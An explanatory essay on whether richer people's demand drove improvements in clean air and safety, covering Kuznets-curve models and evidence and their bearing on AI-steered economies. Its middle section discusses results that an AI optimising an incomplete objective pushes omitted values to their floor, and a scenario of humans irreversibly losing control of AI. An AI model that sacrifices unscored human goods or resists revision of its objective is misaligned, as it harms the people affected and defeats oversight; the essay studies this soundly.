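# How richer people's demand improved clean air, safety and leisure, and whether it would still do so in an economy steered by AI

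## What the income-effect account claims

An unpriced good, or amenity, is something that people value but that has no market price of its own, such as clean air, safety or free time. Many countries have more of these goods now than they had when they were poor. One explanation, the income-effect account, is that these goods improved with economic growth because richer people demanded more of them.

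The improvement needs explaining because the organisations that run most of a modern economy aim at other things. Firms pursue profit, and a factory that releases its smoke for free earns more than one that pays for a filter. Governments pursue growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and smoke does not count against GDP. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), written by an independent expert group, describes how GDP began as a measure of the scale of economic activity and slowly came to be used as a measure of whole societies' well-being, a purpose it was not designed for. GDP became a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want but leaves some of it out.

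The United States is a good example of a country that aimed at output and also got much cleaner air. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Air Quality* reports that between 1970 and 2025 GDP grew by 349 per cent and the distance people drove by 197 per cent, while total emissions of the six main air pollutants fell by 78 per cent. But in 2025 about 115 million Americans still lived in counties where the air broke at least one national standard, and levels of airborne dust (the PM10 measure) were 23 per cent higher than in 2010.

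People disagree about why the air got cleaner. *U.S. Fossil Fuel Environmentalism* (Bradley, 2026), a post on a free-market advocacy blog, relays the Institute for Energy Research's view that the cause was wealth and market incentives, not central planning. The EPA credits new technology and the Clean Air Act, the 1970 law under which it sets national limits on pollution. These explanations are compatible, since richer voters may have been the people who wanted the Act. But the technology may also have been developed for unrelated reasons, and would have cleaned the air whatever people wanted. The income-effect account is a claim about cause, so a chart showing that pollution fell as the country got richer is not enough to establish it.

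### What richer people would pay

When people get richer, they want more of most things they value, which economists call the income effect. A raise therefore gives a worker a reason to take more time off. But it also gives the worker a reason to work more, known as the substitution effect, because each hour off now means giving up more pay. Leisure grows with wages only where the income effect is stronger.

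For a good without a price, economists ask what a person would pay if they could. Willingness to pay for cleaner air is the sum that, if it left a person's income at the same moment as the air improved, would leave them exactly as well off as before. Write v for well-being, y for income, and q₀ and q₁ for air quality before and after. With all other prices unchanged, willingness to pay (WTP) is the number that solves

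v(q₁, y − WTP) = v(q₀, y).

Its income elasticity is the percentage by which this sum rises when income rises by one per cent.

This differs from the ordinary income elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the *quantity* people buy when their income rises by one per cent. The ordinary version suits restaurant meals, because diners decide how many to buy. A household cannot choose its own quantity of clean air in the same way, because everyone in a city breathes roughly the same air. But a raise can change how much the household would be willing to pay for a given improvement in that air.

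Flores and Carson (1995), in *The Relationship Between the Income Elasticities of Demand and Willingness to Pay*, worked out how far apart the two can be. For a small improvement in a single public good, their result comes down to a division:

income elasticity of WTP = income elasticity of demand ÷ elasticity of substitution.

The divisor, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily other things money can buy replace the good. If an air purifier and weekends in the hills are nearly as good as clean city air, the divisor is large and willingness to pay hardly changes with income. If nothing can replace clean air, the divisor is close to zero and willingness to pay rises steeply with income. With several public goods, willingness to pay for one can even fall as income rises, although richer people would choose more of all of them if they could. In Flores and Carson's example, a rich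 person may want proportionately more loaves of bread than a poor person, but it does not follow that they would pay proportionately more for the same loaf.

Many economists had thought of a clean environment as a luxury, something on which people spend a growing share of income as they get richer, but then found in surveys that willingness to pay for it grew more slowly than income. Some critics took this as a reason to distrust the surveys. Flores and Carson showed that a clean environment can be a luxury even if willingness to pay for it grows more slowly than income, and they expected this slower growth to be the rule. Part of their reason is that people already get a great deal without paying for it directly, so a one per cent rise in money income raises the total value of what they have to live on by less than one per cent.

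Survey results have remained similar. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies that asked people what they would pay for some benefit of nature. The central estimate of the elasticity was about 0.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Estimates for particular benefits ranged from about 0.4 for water purification and waste treatment to 0.9 for spiritual and religious values.

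If a household with an income of $40,000 would pay $100 a year for some improvement, then at an elasticity of 0.6 it would pay about $152 on an income of $80,000. That is about half as much again, but a smaller share of its income, 0.19 per cent instead of 0.25. The survey evidence gives decent support to the first step of the income-effect account. But the surveys asked about nature, not safety or leisure, and they mostly compare different groups of people, while the account is about the same people growing richer. Whether pollution then falls depends on whether the amount people would pay rises faster than the cost of cleaning up after an ever larger output.

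### How the demand reaches producers

People's wants affect what firms make and how they make it only through certain routes, which together form the demand channel. Three of these routes matter most for unpriced goods.

Richer people can buy cleaner air through housing. A family with a bigger income pays extra for a house on a street with less traffic, and the extra is in effect a price for cleaner air. But this does little to reduce pollution, because the exhaust fumes remain and someone poorer now lives in the cheaper house. The air gets cleaner only if someone who gains from higher house prices, such as a developer or a town that relies on property tax, can reduce the traffic.

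Wage bargaining has more effect on conditions inside the firm. Suppose that fifty roofers will work without a guard rail only if each gets an extra $1,000 a year. The danger then costs their employer $50,000 a year, so a rail costing $80,000 a year isn't worth buying. Some years later, the roofers have savings and other job offers, and they hold out for $2,000 each. The danger now costs $100,000 a year, so the employer puts up the rail. This is the neatest version of the income-effect account, because once workers are expensive to endanger, the employer can be moved by profit alone, without caring about them. But it requires roofers who know the risk and can afford to refuse the work.

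Neither route does much to clean the air over a whole city. Each household will breathe the cleaner air whether or not it has paid, so each has a reason to leave the paying to others. Voting and law avoid this problem because an emissions limit binds every factory. Economists have relied heavily on this route to explain the environmental Kuznets curve, the pattern in which pollution first rises and then falls as income per person grows. Barrett and Graddy (1998), in *Freedom, Growth, and the Environment*, describe the usual belief that as incomes rise, citizens demand a better environment and the political system delivers it. If so, a country where citizens can speak and vote freely should be cleaner than an equally rich one where they cannot. Barrett and Graddy found this for a number of pollution measures, though not all.

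The political route does not guarantee that pollution will fall. Jones and Manuelli (1995), in *A Positive Model of Growth and Pollution Controls*, built a growth model in which societies choose their pollution rules collectively, and in one possible outcome pollution keeps rising towards a ceiling and never falls. A government can also undo what an earlier one enacted. The EPA reported that emissions of five of seven major pollutants had fallen between 2020 and 2024, but Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution fell during Biden's term, EPA reports*, noted that the report came out as the next administration was rolling back regulations.

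### A theorem that seems to predict the opposite

The income-effect account interests AI researchers because of a mathematical result about machines with incomplete goals. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A machine changes the world on this person's behalf, but its score depends on only some of the attributes. The set of possible worlds is fixed, and at its edge more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot go. The machine raises its score as high as these limits allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its floor. If clean air, for example, were missing from the score and still above its floor, the machine could score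 higher by giving up a little clean air for more of an attribute that does count, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this final state may not be bad, since a floor can be quite tolerable. Their second theorem gives two conditions for real harm. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must have a low enough floor. The person's well-being then eventually falls below any given level. In one of their examples, a website's designers want advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and a healthy community, but score its recommendation system on only two of the four. Well-being rises at first and later falls, whichever two they pick.

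If the score is GDP or profit, it leaves out air, safety and leisure. People have spent two centuries trying to raise it, and in many rich countries the missing goods improved, so growth looks like a counterexample. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* contains the nearest published version of this objection, which concerns companies. It reruns the standard argument that AI will end in catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI", and arrives at a doom that few people expect from corporations. One could answer that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in. AI Impacts replies that the original argument then has to mention this difference.

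Some people would reject the objection outright because they do not regard growth as a success. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI also has an economic alignment problem, and that building advanced AI in a growth-based economy is likely to increase social and environmental risks. The United Nations group grants that growth has helped lengthen lives, but adds that greenhouse gas emissions remain far above a safe level. Even so, the goods that did improve need an explanation, and several have been proposed.

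The most obvious objection, that growth enlarges what is possible whereas the theorem holds it fixed, is weak. However large the economy, a machine that gives no weight to clean air would still sacrifice it for any extra output. A better objection is that some amenities do not compete with output. Healthy workers produce more, so a firm that cares only about output has some reason to look after their health, and the theorem assumes there is no such overlap.

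Another possible explanation is that firms and governments are not very good at pursuing their targets. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes brings about catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's abilities to the right level even produces valuable results. On this view, people got clean air because the optimisers of the twentieth century were not very capable, so the record gives little reason to expect the same from better ones.

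The income-effect account says instead that people who cared about the missing goods were steering the economy. A second version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows for this. In it, the person can stop the machine at regular intervals and give it a new score, built each time from the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. The person then gains at every step until the attributes matter about equally by that measure, provided that the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and does not obstruct the revisions. Rising income fits this model fairly well. Once most families have a car, a second car adds less than cleaner air would, and people revise the target through danger pay or an emissions limit.

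If amenities held up because optimisers were clumsy, they should have done so even where ordinary people had no say over production. If people's demand was steering production, amenities should have done worse wherever something blocked that influence. History has enough cases of both kinds for a rough test of the two explanations.

The test matters more if AI systems take over most paid work. The LessWrong essay *alignment is not all you need* raises the question of how people would keep any economic power in that event, even if whoever builds the AI has no wish to dominate them. The answer depends on the route by which people's demand takes effect. The family needed money to buy the quieter house, but it could have come from any source. The roofers needed an employer who could not do without them. The emissions limit needed no one's labour, only a government that still had to listen to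 voters. It therefore matters in each case which route the demand took, and whether that route works only while people earn, buy, vote or work.

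## A model of when richer people choose cleaner and safer lives

Richer people are willing to pay more for clean air, but a bigger economy produces more smoke. A model can show when willingness to pay grows fast enough to bring pollution down. *Are There Limits to Growth?* (Stokey 1998) presents such a model. It produces an environmental Kuznets curve, and its simplest version takes only a few lines.

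Imagine an economy with one person in it. She produces, consumes and breathes the air, and she decides how dirty her production will be. Let A stand for technology, measured as the most she could consume if she did nothing about pollution. She chooses a number x between 0 and 1. Setting x = 1 gives her the most output and the most smoke, and lower values give her less of both. Her consumption c and pollution p are

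c = Ax and p = Ax^β, with β above 1.

Because β is above 1, pollution falls faster than consumption when she lowers x. If β = 3, going from x = 1 to x = 0.9 costs her 10 per cent of her consumption and removes 27 per cent of the pollution. Her well-being is

U = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − (B/γ)p^γ,

with log c as the first term if σ = 1. That term is what she gets from consuming, and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as she gets richer. When her consumption doubles, the next unit is worth half as much to her if σ = 1, and a quarter as much if σ = 2. The other term is the harm from pollution. With γ above 1, each further unit of smoke hurts more than the one before. B is the human weight, meaning how much the harm done to people counts in decisions about production.

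### What she would pay and what cleaning costs

Her marginal willingness to pay is the consumption she would give up to have one small unit less of pollution. It equals the harm that unit does, divided by the value to her of a unit of consumption:

marginal WTP = Bp^(γ−1) ÷ c^(−σ) = Bp^(γ−1)c^σ.

At a given level of pollution, one per cent more consumption raises this sum by σ per cent, so σ is the income elasticity of marginal willingness to pay, with consumption used in place of income.

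Cleaning also costs her more as she gets richer. Giving up one per cent of her consumption always removes about β per cent of the pollution, but one per cent of a large consumption is a bigger sacrifice than one per cent of a small one. Removing one unit of pollution costs her c/(βp). She keeps cleaning until this cost equals what she would pay, and setting the two equal gives

βBp^γ = c^(1−σ).

Suppose technology improves after she has begun to clean. If pollution stayed the same, the cost of removing another unit would rise in proportion to c, and her willingness to pay for it would rise in proportion to c^σ. If σ is above 1, her willingness to pay grows faster than the cost, so she reduces pollution. If σ = 1, the two grow together and pollution stays the same. If σ is below 1, she still lowers x, but not by enough to offset the larger output, so pollution rises.

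When she is poor, she does not clean at all, because even the first unit of cleaning costs more than she is willing to pay. She keeps x at 1, so pollution rises one for one with A. This is the rising half of the environmental Kuznets curve, which appears for any value of σ, while the falling half appears only if σ is above 1.

Take β = 3, γ = 2 and B = 1/3. She then begins to clean at exactly A = 1, where her consumption and pollution are both 1. Beyond that point pollution equals A^(2(1−σ)/(5+σ)). By the time technology is ten times better, she has chosen the following:

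| σ | Choice x | Consumption | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 5.3 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.52 |

If she had never cleaned, consumption and pollution would both be 10. In all three rows she is much richer and cleans much more than at A = 1, but the air is better only in the row with σ = 2.

This is a problem for the income-effect account, because Drupp, Turk and colleagues pooled surveys and found an elasticity of about 0.6. With σ = 0.6, pollution at A = 10 would be about 1.39 and still rising. American air would then have kept getting dirtier, though more slowly than the economy grew. Instead it got much cleaner. The model also makes clean air implausibly expensive. With σ = 2 the woman gives up 63 per cent of what she could consume, whereas rich countries spend at most a few per cent of their output on controlling pollution. Both problems suggest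 that the formula for cleaning is too pessimistic.

### If cleaning gets cheaper with scale

The threshold of 1 comes from that formula. More generally, pollution falls if willingness to pay grows faster with consumption than the cost of removing a unit of pollution does. If the cost rose by only half a per cent for each per cent of extra consumption, an elasticity of 0.6 would be enough. Pollution could also fall without any change in people's choices if engineers kept finding cleaner methods for other reasons. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and each unit of output gets 5 per cent cleaner, pollution falls by about 2 per cent a year.

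Andreoni and Levinson (2001), in *The simple analytics of the environmental Kuznets curve*, get the whole curve from the technology of cleaning. Their person has resources M, which she splits between consumption C and environmental effort E. Each unit of consumption makes one unit of pollution, and effort removes some of it:

P = C − C^a E^b.

In their simplest case, her well-being is C − P. However rich she is, she will give up exactly one unit of consumption to be rid of one unit of pollution, so her marginal willingness to pay has an income elasticity of zero. With these preferences, pollution in Stokey's model would rise forever.

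Here the result depends on a + b. If the sum is above 1, cleaning has increasing returns to scale, so doubling both the smoke and the effort removes more than twice as much smoke. With a = b = 0.75, for example, she puts half of her resources into each use. Pollution is 0.125 at M = 0.5 and about 0.15 at M = 1, then falls to 0.10 at M = 1.5 and to zero at M = 2. She spends the same share on cleaning throughout and doesn't want clean air any more than she did at the start. Pollution grows in proportion to her resources if a + b equals 1, and faster than her resources if the sum is below 1.

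Andreoni and Levinson also prove a general version, in which increasing returns eventually bring pollution back to zero under mild assumptions about what people want. A later correction, *A note on ‘the simple analytics of the Environmental Kuznets Curve’* (2006), adds the requirement that returns to scale in cleaning exceed those in making the pollution. The example meets this requirement because doubling consumption only doubles the smoke.

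There is good evidence that pollution control in power stations has increasing returns. Andreoni and Levinson cite a 1978 EPA study of the cost of removing 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide produced by burning high-sulphur coal. The cost was 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for a 25-megawatt boiler and 0.8 cents for a 1,000-megawatt one. In their own data on American states and industries from 1977 to 1994, larger industries spent proportionally less on controlling pollution.

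The inference from large boilers to rich countries is weaker. Andreoni and Levinson show that countries with higher income per person have larger oil-fired power stations and refineries, which would let them use the cheaper methods. But a country can also have large power stations because it has a large population. If scale were all that mattered, cleaning should be cheaper in populous poor countries than in small rich ones.

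The increasing-returns explanation replaces only part of the income-effect account. People don't have to want clean air more as they get richer, but they still have to want it and be able to act on that, since a person who put no value on clean air would spend nothing on effort at any scale. Andreoni and Levinson warn against concluding that growth makes regulation unnecessary. In a version of the model with many people, each of whom considers only the harm to herself, pollution still rises and then falls as incomes grow, but it is too high at every income because nobody counts the harm her pollution does to others.

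### The same choice when the danger is extinction

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply Stokey's trade-off to existential risk, meaning the danger that humanity dies out or suffers some other disaster that is just as bad and just as lasting. Their model has a planner who chooses for all of humanity. Consumption is again C = Ax, and technology grows at a steady rate. In place of pollution there is a hazard rate δ, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet:

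δ = δ̄A^α x^β, with α above 0 and β above both α and 1.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. Lowering x means giving up consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky production method or paying for systems that detect new diseases. The condition that β exceeds α means that the hazard would fall if society held its consumption constant and put everything it gained from new technology into safety.

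The planner compares consumption now with the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy. Write v for that value, and keep σ for the speed at which extra consumption loses its appeal (Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it γ). Once it is worth giving up any consumption at all, the best choice satisfies

βδv = C^(1−σ).

This is the pollution equation with the expected loss δv in place of the harm Bp^γ. If σ is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks as people get richer. The value of the future, v, rises towards a ceiling, so the hazard δ has to fall to keep the two sides equal.

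The hazard therefore follows its own Kuznets curve. While people are poor, the planner accepts every risky technology in full and the hazard grows along with A. After a certain date, the planner gives up more and more of what people could consume, so consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than technology would allow.

Humanity's chance of surviving depends on the total hazard over all future time. A constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. But if the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent and shrinks by 0.4 per cent of its value each year, the total is 0.25, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 78 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that the planner's hazard falls fast enough for this only if σ is above 1. At σ = 1 it falls too slowly, and below 1 it levels off above zero,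 so in both cases a catastrophe eventually happens.

### Why safety is a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner summarize the mechanism as "Safety is a luxury". As people get richer, an extra purchase is worth less to them, and being alive to enjoy all their other purchases is worth more. If σ = 1.5 and consumption C is measured in multiples of the level at which life is only just worth living, a year of life is worth 2(√C − 1) years of consumption. That is four years of consumption at C = 9 and ten at C = 36. Since each year's consumption is also four times as large at C = 36, the amount a person would give up for another year of life is ten times as large.

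The idea comes from economists' work on health. Aschenbrenner (2019), in an earlier paper also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, takes it from Hall and Jones (2007). They showed that, under many ordinary assumptions about preferences, richer people gain more from buying extra days of life than from consuming more each day. Jones (2016) put this into a model of growth in which researchers can work either on ordinary goods or on ways of saving lives. As people get richer, the best policy moves effort towards saving lives, and consumption grows more slowly than it could. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that growth does harm in that model only by competing with safety for researchers. In Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year. Jones (2024) asks how much existential risk would be worth accepting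 for the growth that AI could bring.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate their curve with a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year today, an often-cited figure from Stern (2007), and technology growth at 2 per cent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent. They chose some of the numbers to make the picture clear, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast. With these numbers, their formulas imply that in the long run consumption grows by 0.8 per cent a year instead of 2, and the hazard falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so halving it would take more than 170 years.

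They take σ = 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, well above the surveys' estimate of 0.6 for nature. The figures may differ because money can buy substitutes for some goods but not others. In Stokey's model, nothing the woman buys protects her from smoke that is already in the air. If she could buy an air purifier, her willingness to pay for cleaner air would rise more slowly with her income, as Flores and Carson's division by the elasticity of substitution implies. Nobody can buy a substitute for avoiding extinction, so the higher figure may suit catastrophe better than smoke. The pay workers accept for dangerous jobs is more direct evidence about ordinary safety.

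The simulated planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, which does not match reality. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that people spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this figure is far too low as a measure of what people give up for safety, because it leaves out the consumption lost to safety rules. The planner spends nothing at first because the formula gives the first spending on safety only a limited benefit, as Stokey's model does for the first unit of cleaning. If the first spending were extremely effective, people would start earlier, and spending and danger could rise together for a while.

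### Whether faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if wealth makes people choose safety, getting rich sooner usually reduces the total danger. Even if all progress stopped, existing technology would still pose some risk every year. Faster growth shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage, and the prospect of a richer future gives them more reason to protect it now. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

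This argument works best for dangers that last as long as a technology exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), a model of how regulators might slow down AI companies, calls this state hazard. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more powerful system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far the technology moves, not how fast, so faster growth brings the same risky steps forward without removing any. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a planner's growing demand for safety can still produce a Kuznets curve in this case, but faster growth can either raise or lower the total risk.

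How quickly the danger arrives also matters. Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which people have a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI over 18 months of full-speed development. If the danger were anything like that, a demand for safety that grows with income over decades would come too late, and safety rules would have to work at the level of wealth people already have.

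### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall at all. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he examines the belief that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period, after which existential risk will drop to a very low level. He thinks a 2020 draft of Aschenbrenner's model is probably the best argument for this belief, but he finds it unconvincing.

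In the 2020 model, as in the 2019 one, the hazard rises with total consumption and falls with total production of safety goods. Thorstad objects that most people who worry about extinction fear advances in AI and biology, not consumption. He doubts that replacing consumption with technology in the formula would preserve the results, because technology plays a different role in the model, as an input to production on which both consumption and safety depend.

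He also objects that moving workers and researchers into safety work does not always make people safer. For example, humanity would have to be able to deflect asteroids to be fully safe from them. But the same technology could send an asteroid towards the Earth, and some of the people most worried about extinction think developing it would do more harm than good.

Thorstad's last objection is that Aschenbrenner assumes society divides its resources in the best way. But countries have the same incentive as households in a smoky city to let others pay. Short election cycles also make governments neglect distant dangers, even when voters would gain from preventing them.

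Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are right on the main point, because technology now raises the hazard directly and the model still produces a Kuznets curve. But the asteroid objection now applies to the condition that β exceeds α, which guarantees that society can always turn better technology into less danger without consuming less than before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if this were false, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. They defend the condition as necessary for the question to be interesting, which is reasonable but does not show that the condition is true.

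Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume a good planner. Their planner does not need to care much about the distant future, since the result holds at any discount rate, and this partly answers Thorstad's concern about impatience. But the planner still counts the loss to everyone and can make the whole economy pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth could raise the danger if policy fails badly enough.

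### Who chooses x

Stokey's model has the same gap. The woman who chooses x both runs the factory and breathes its smoke, so the factory does what she wants. In most real economies, the firm that chooses x suffers little of the harm.

A firm that doesn't suffer from pollution can still have reason to limit it if the people who do suffer can put a price on it. In the earlier example with σ = 2, suppose a firm that cares only about profit produces everything and pays a tax on each unit of smoke. At A = 10, a tax of 2.4 units of consumption leads the firm to choose x = 0.37, the same value the woman chose for herself. Stokey favours taxes and tradable pollution permits over direct regulation because they give people the right incentives to build up capital.

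But somebody has to keep raising the tax. At A = 1 the right tax is 0.33. By A = 10 consumption has grown less than fourfold, but the right tax has grown about sevenfold because people have become much less willing to put up with smoke. If the tax stays at 0.33, the firm chooses x = 1 and pollution reaches 10, nearly twenty times what people would choose. They want clean air as much as the woman did, but the firm has no reason to provide it. The same happens if whoever sets the tax gives no weight to the harm. If they give it some weight, but less than people would, cleaning starts later.

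Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say the Kuznets curve for existential risk applies only in an economy where humans are still in charge, and can fail even there if people do not coordinate. A country that gives up consumption to make a dangerous technology safer bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with everyone else. If it is racing a rival, it may also lose its lead. Its government might therefore choose an x close to 1 even if its citizens have a σ well above 1 and a strong wish to survive.

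## City air and rivers compared across countries

Economists compared places at different income levels to find out whether pollution falls as people get richer, as models show it can. The first comparison came out of a dispute over the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose critics expected growth to damage Mexico's environment. In 1991 the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger answered them with measurements from cities around the world. The concentrations of several air pollutants peaked at roughly Mexico's income per person at the time, so Grossman and Krueger argued that further growth would make Mexico cleaner.

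Grossman and Krueger's *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1994; journal version 1995) added rivers to the comparison. The readings came from the Global Environmental Monitoring System (GEMS), a network of measuring stations sponsored by the World Health Organization and the United Nations. Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson later reanalysed the air data in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2002). They report that between 1977 and 1988, stations measured sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, in 77 cities in 42 countries, heavy particles in 62 cities in 29 countries, and smoke in 30 cities in 19 countries. The river stations measured oxygen, contamination from faeces, and heavy metals.

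Grossman and Krueger then fitted the same equation to each pollutant:

pollution = β₁G + β₂G² + β₃G³ + β₄L + β₅L² + β₆L³ + local features + error.

G is the country's income per person in the year of the reading, and L is its average income over the three years before. Past income matters because a country that has been rich for some time has had longer to pass laws and replace old furnaces. The squared and cubed terms let the curve bend twice, so it can show pollution rising, falling and rising again if the data follow that pattern. The local features include the year, population density, and whether the station was in a city centre or near the coast.

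For most indicators, pollution first rose with income and then fell. Most of the turning points came before a country's income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars, which would be more than twice as high in 2015 prices. Sulphur dioxide peaked at about $4,000. Heavy particles, by contrast, fell as income rose even among the poorest countries.

Torras and Boyce (1998), in *Income, inequality, and pollution*, count 12 of the 14 indicators as supporting the curve. They also point out, as Grossman and Krueger did not, that in eight of the 12, pollution starts to rise again at high incomes. For sulphur dioxide, this happens above roughly $14,000, a level some rich countries had already passed.

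Others drew strong conclusions from the falling part of the curve. The economist Wilfred Beckerman wrote in 1992 that becoming rich was the best, and probably the only, way for most countries to get a decent environment. Grossman and Krueger were more careful, writing that "there is no reason to believe the process is an automatic one". They suspected that the strongest link between income and pollution was policy, because people demanded more attention to their living conditions as they became more prosperous, and governments responded with stricter standards and better enforcement.

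This is the income-effect account, but Grossman and Krueger did not test it. Their equation relates pollution to income, with no variables for what might link the two. It would give the same curve whether voters demanded clean air, rich economies shifted from steel to banking, or engineers built better furnaces to save fuel. Levinson, one of the economists who re-examined the data, argued in *The Ups and Downs of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Levinson 2000) that the evidence had established only that pollution need not rise with growth. He added that an inverted U is not evidence of good policy, as his model with Andreoni also shows.

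### Scale, composition and technique

Economists divide a change in pollution into three parts. The scale effect is the pollution that extra output would add if a country kept making the same things in the same way. The composition effect comes from a change in what the country makes, and the technique effect comes from a change in how it makes those things.

Suppose a country produces 50 units of factory goods, each of which gives off 2 units of smoke, and 50 units of services, which give off none. It emits 100 units of smoke. If its output doubles and nothing else changes, its smoke doubles to 200. If factory goods also shrink from half of its output to 30 per cent, it makes 60 of them and emits 120 units of smoke. If filters also halve the smoke from each factory good, the total falls to 60.

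The move into services could not have brought smoke below 100 on its own, because the country still makes more factory goods than before. Torras and Boyce make the general point that a shift toward cleaner industries can outweigh growth only if dirty industries shrink in absolute size. For that to happen, people must buy less of what those industries make as they get richer, or buy it from abroad. Torras and Boyce think it unlikely that people buy less. If that is right, a large fall in pollution has to come from cleaner techniques or from imports.

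*The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern 2015) reviews studies that break down actual changes in emissions by cause. It concludes that emissions fell mainly because techniques improved over time, especially those aimed at reducing emissions. Changes in what countries produced mattered in some places, but less on average.

The reason the techniques improved matters for the income-effect account. Torras and Boyce borrow a distinction from the economist John Hicks between autonomous innovation, which would have happened anyway, and induced innovation, which responds to economic pressure. They argue that if richer countries were regularly cleaner because of their techniques, the innovation was probably induced. They suspect that government policy did more to induce it than fuel prices or green consumers did. That is plausible, but the argument assumes that richer countries are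 regularly cleaner, which turned out to be hard to establish.

### Corrected data and other ways to draw the curve

Harbaugh and colleagues first reproduced the sulphur dioxide result exactly, then ran the same equation on corrected readings. The corrections were large. Among the 485 pairs of old and new sulphur dioxide readings they could match most confidently, the correlation was only 0.75. In the original smoke data, 76 of the 488 readings were duplicates.

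With corrected readings for the same cities and years, the curve for sulphur dioxide nearly turned upside down. Pollution now fell with income up to about $7,000, rose until about $14,000, and then fell again. Adding all the available readings from 1971 to 1992 made little further difference to the shape. The results for the other two pollutants changed less. Smoke still peaked at about $6,000, and heavy particles still fell with income.

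The sulphur dioxide results also depended on modelling choices on which theory gives little guidance. Pollution fell steadily with income when Harbaugh and colleagues left out the United States and Canada, but rose with income when they used only those two countries. In one version, where they accounted for trade and democracy, the estimated peak came at an income of minus $64,700 per person. The margin of error around the whole curve was wide enough to include pollution that always rises with income, always falls, or rises and then falls. They concluded that the data supported neither the claim that growth helps the environment nor the claim that it harms it.

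In one of their results, sulphur dioxide seemed to rise steadily with income among countries with incomes above $8,000, even though the air in the United States and Canada was getting cleaner. The equation included a separate term for the passing of time, which captured the improvement, and the remaining change in pollution rose with income. Because income and time increase together in a country that grows nearly every year, researchers have to decide how much of a change to attribute to each.

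Stern counts this among the most serious problems with the whole literature. Another is that countries differ in many ways besides income, and if an equation leaves those differences out, their effects may be mistaken for effects of income. A third is that income and emissions both drift over the years, and two drifting series can look related when they are not. He cites a simulation in which Verbeke and De Clercq (2006) generated many unrelated drifting series and found an inverted U between them in 40 per cent of cases.

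To avoid the problem of drift, Stern and his co-workers compared growth rates over several decades instead of levels. They asked whether emissions grew faster in countries where incomes grew faster. For emissions from industry, one per cent more income went with about 0.85 to 0.9 per cent more emissions per person, with no turning point at any income that countries had reached. But sulphur emissions also tended strongly to decline over time, whatever happened to income. For pollutants with such a decline, the rate was between 1 and 1.5 per cent a year in an average country.

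On these estimates, rich countries could get cleaner because they grow slowly, without any turning point at which people become rich enough to want clean air. With an elasticity of 0.9 and a background decline of 1.5 per cent a year, emissions per person fall by 0.6 per cent a year in a rich country growing by 1 per cent, but rise by 3.9 per cent in a middle-income country growing by 6 per cent.

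This is a serious challenge to the income-effect account, but the background decline also needs an explanation. Stern notes that poorer countries often adopt cleaner techniques soon after richer ones do. By the early 1990s most rich countries had greatly reduced the lead in petrol, and so had many poor ones. If voters in rich countries paid for the research and other countries then copied the results, the effect of rich countries' demand would appear as part of the decline that every country shares. Comparisons across countries cannot separate that effect from the effect of inventions that did not result from demand for clean air.

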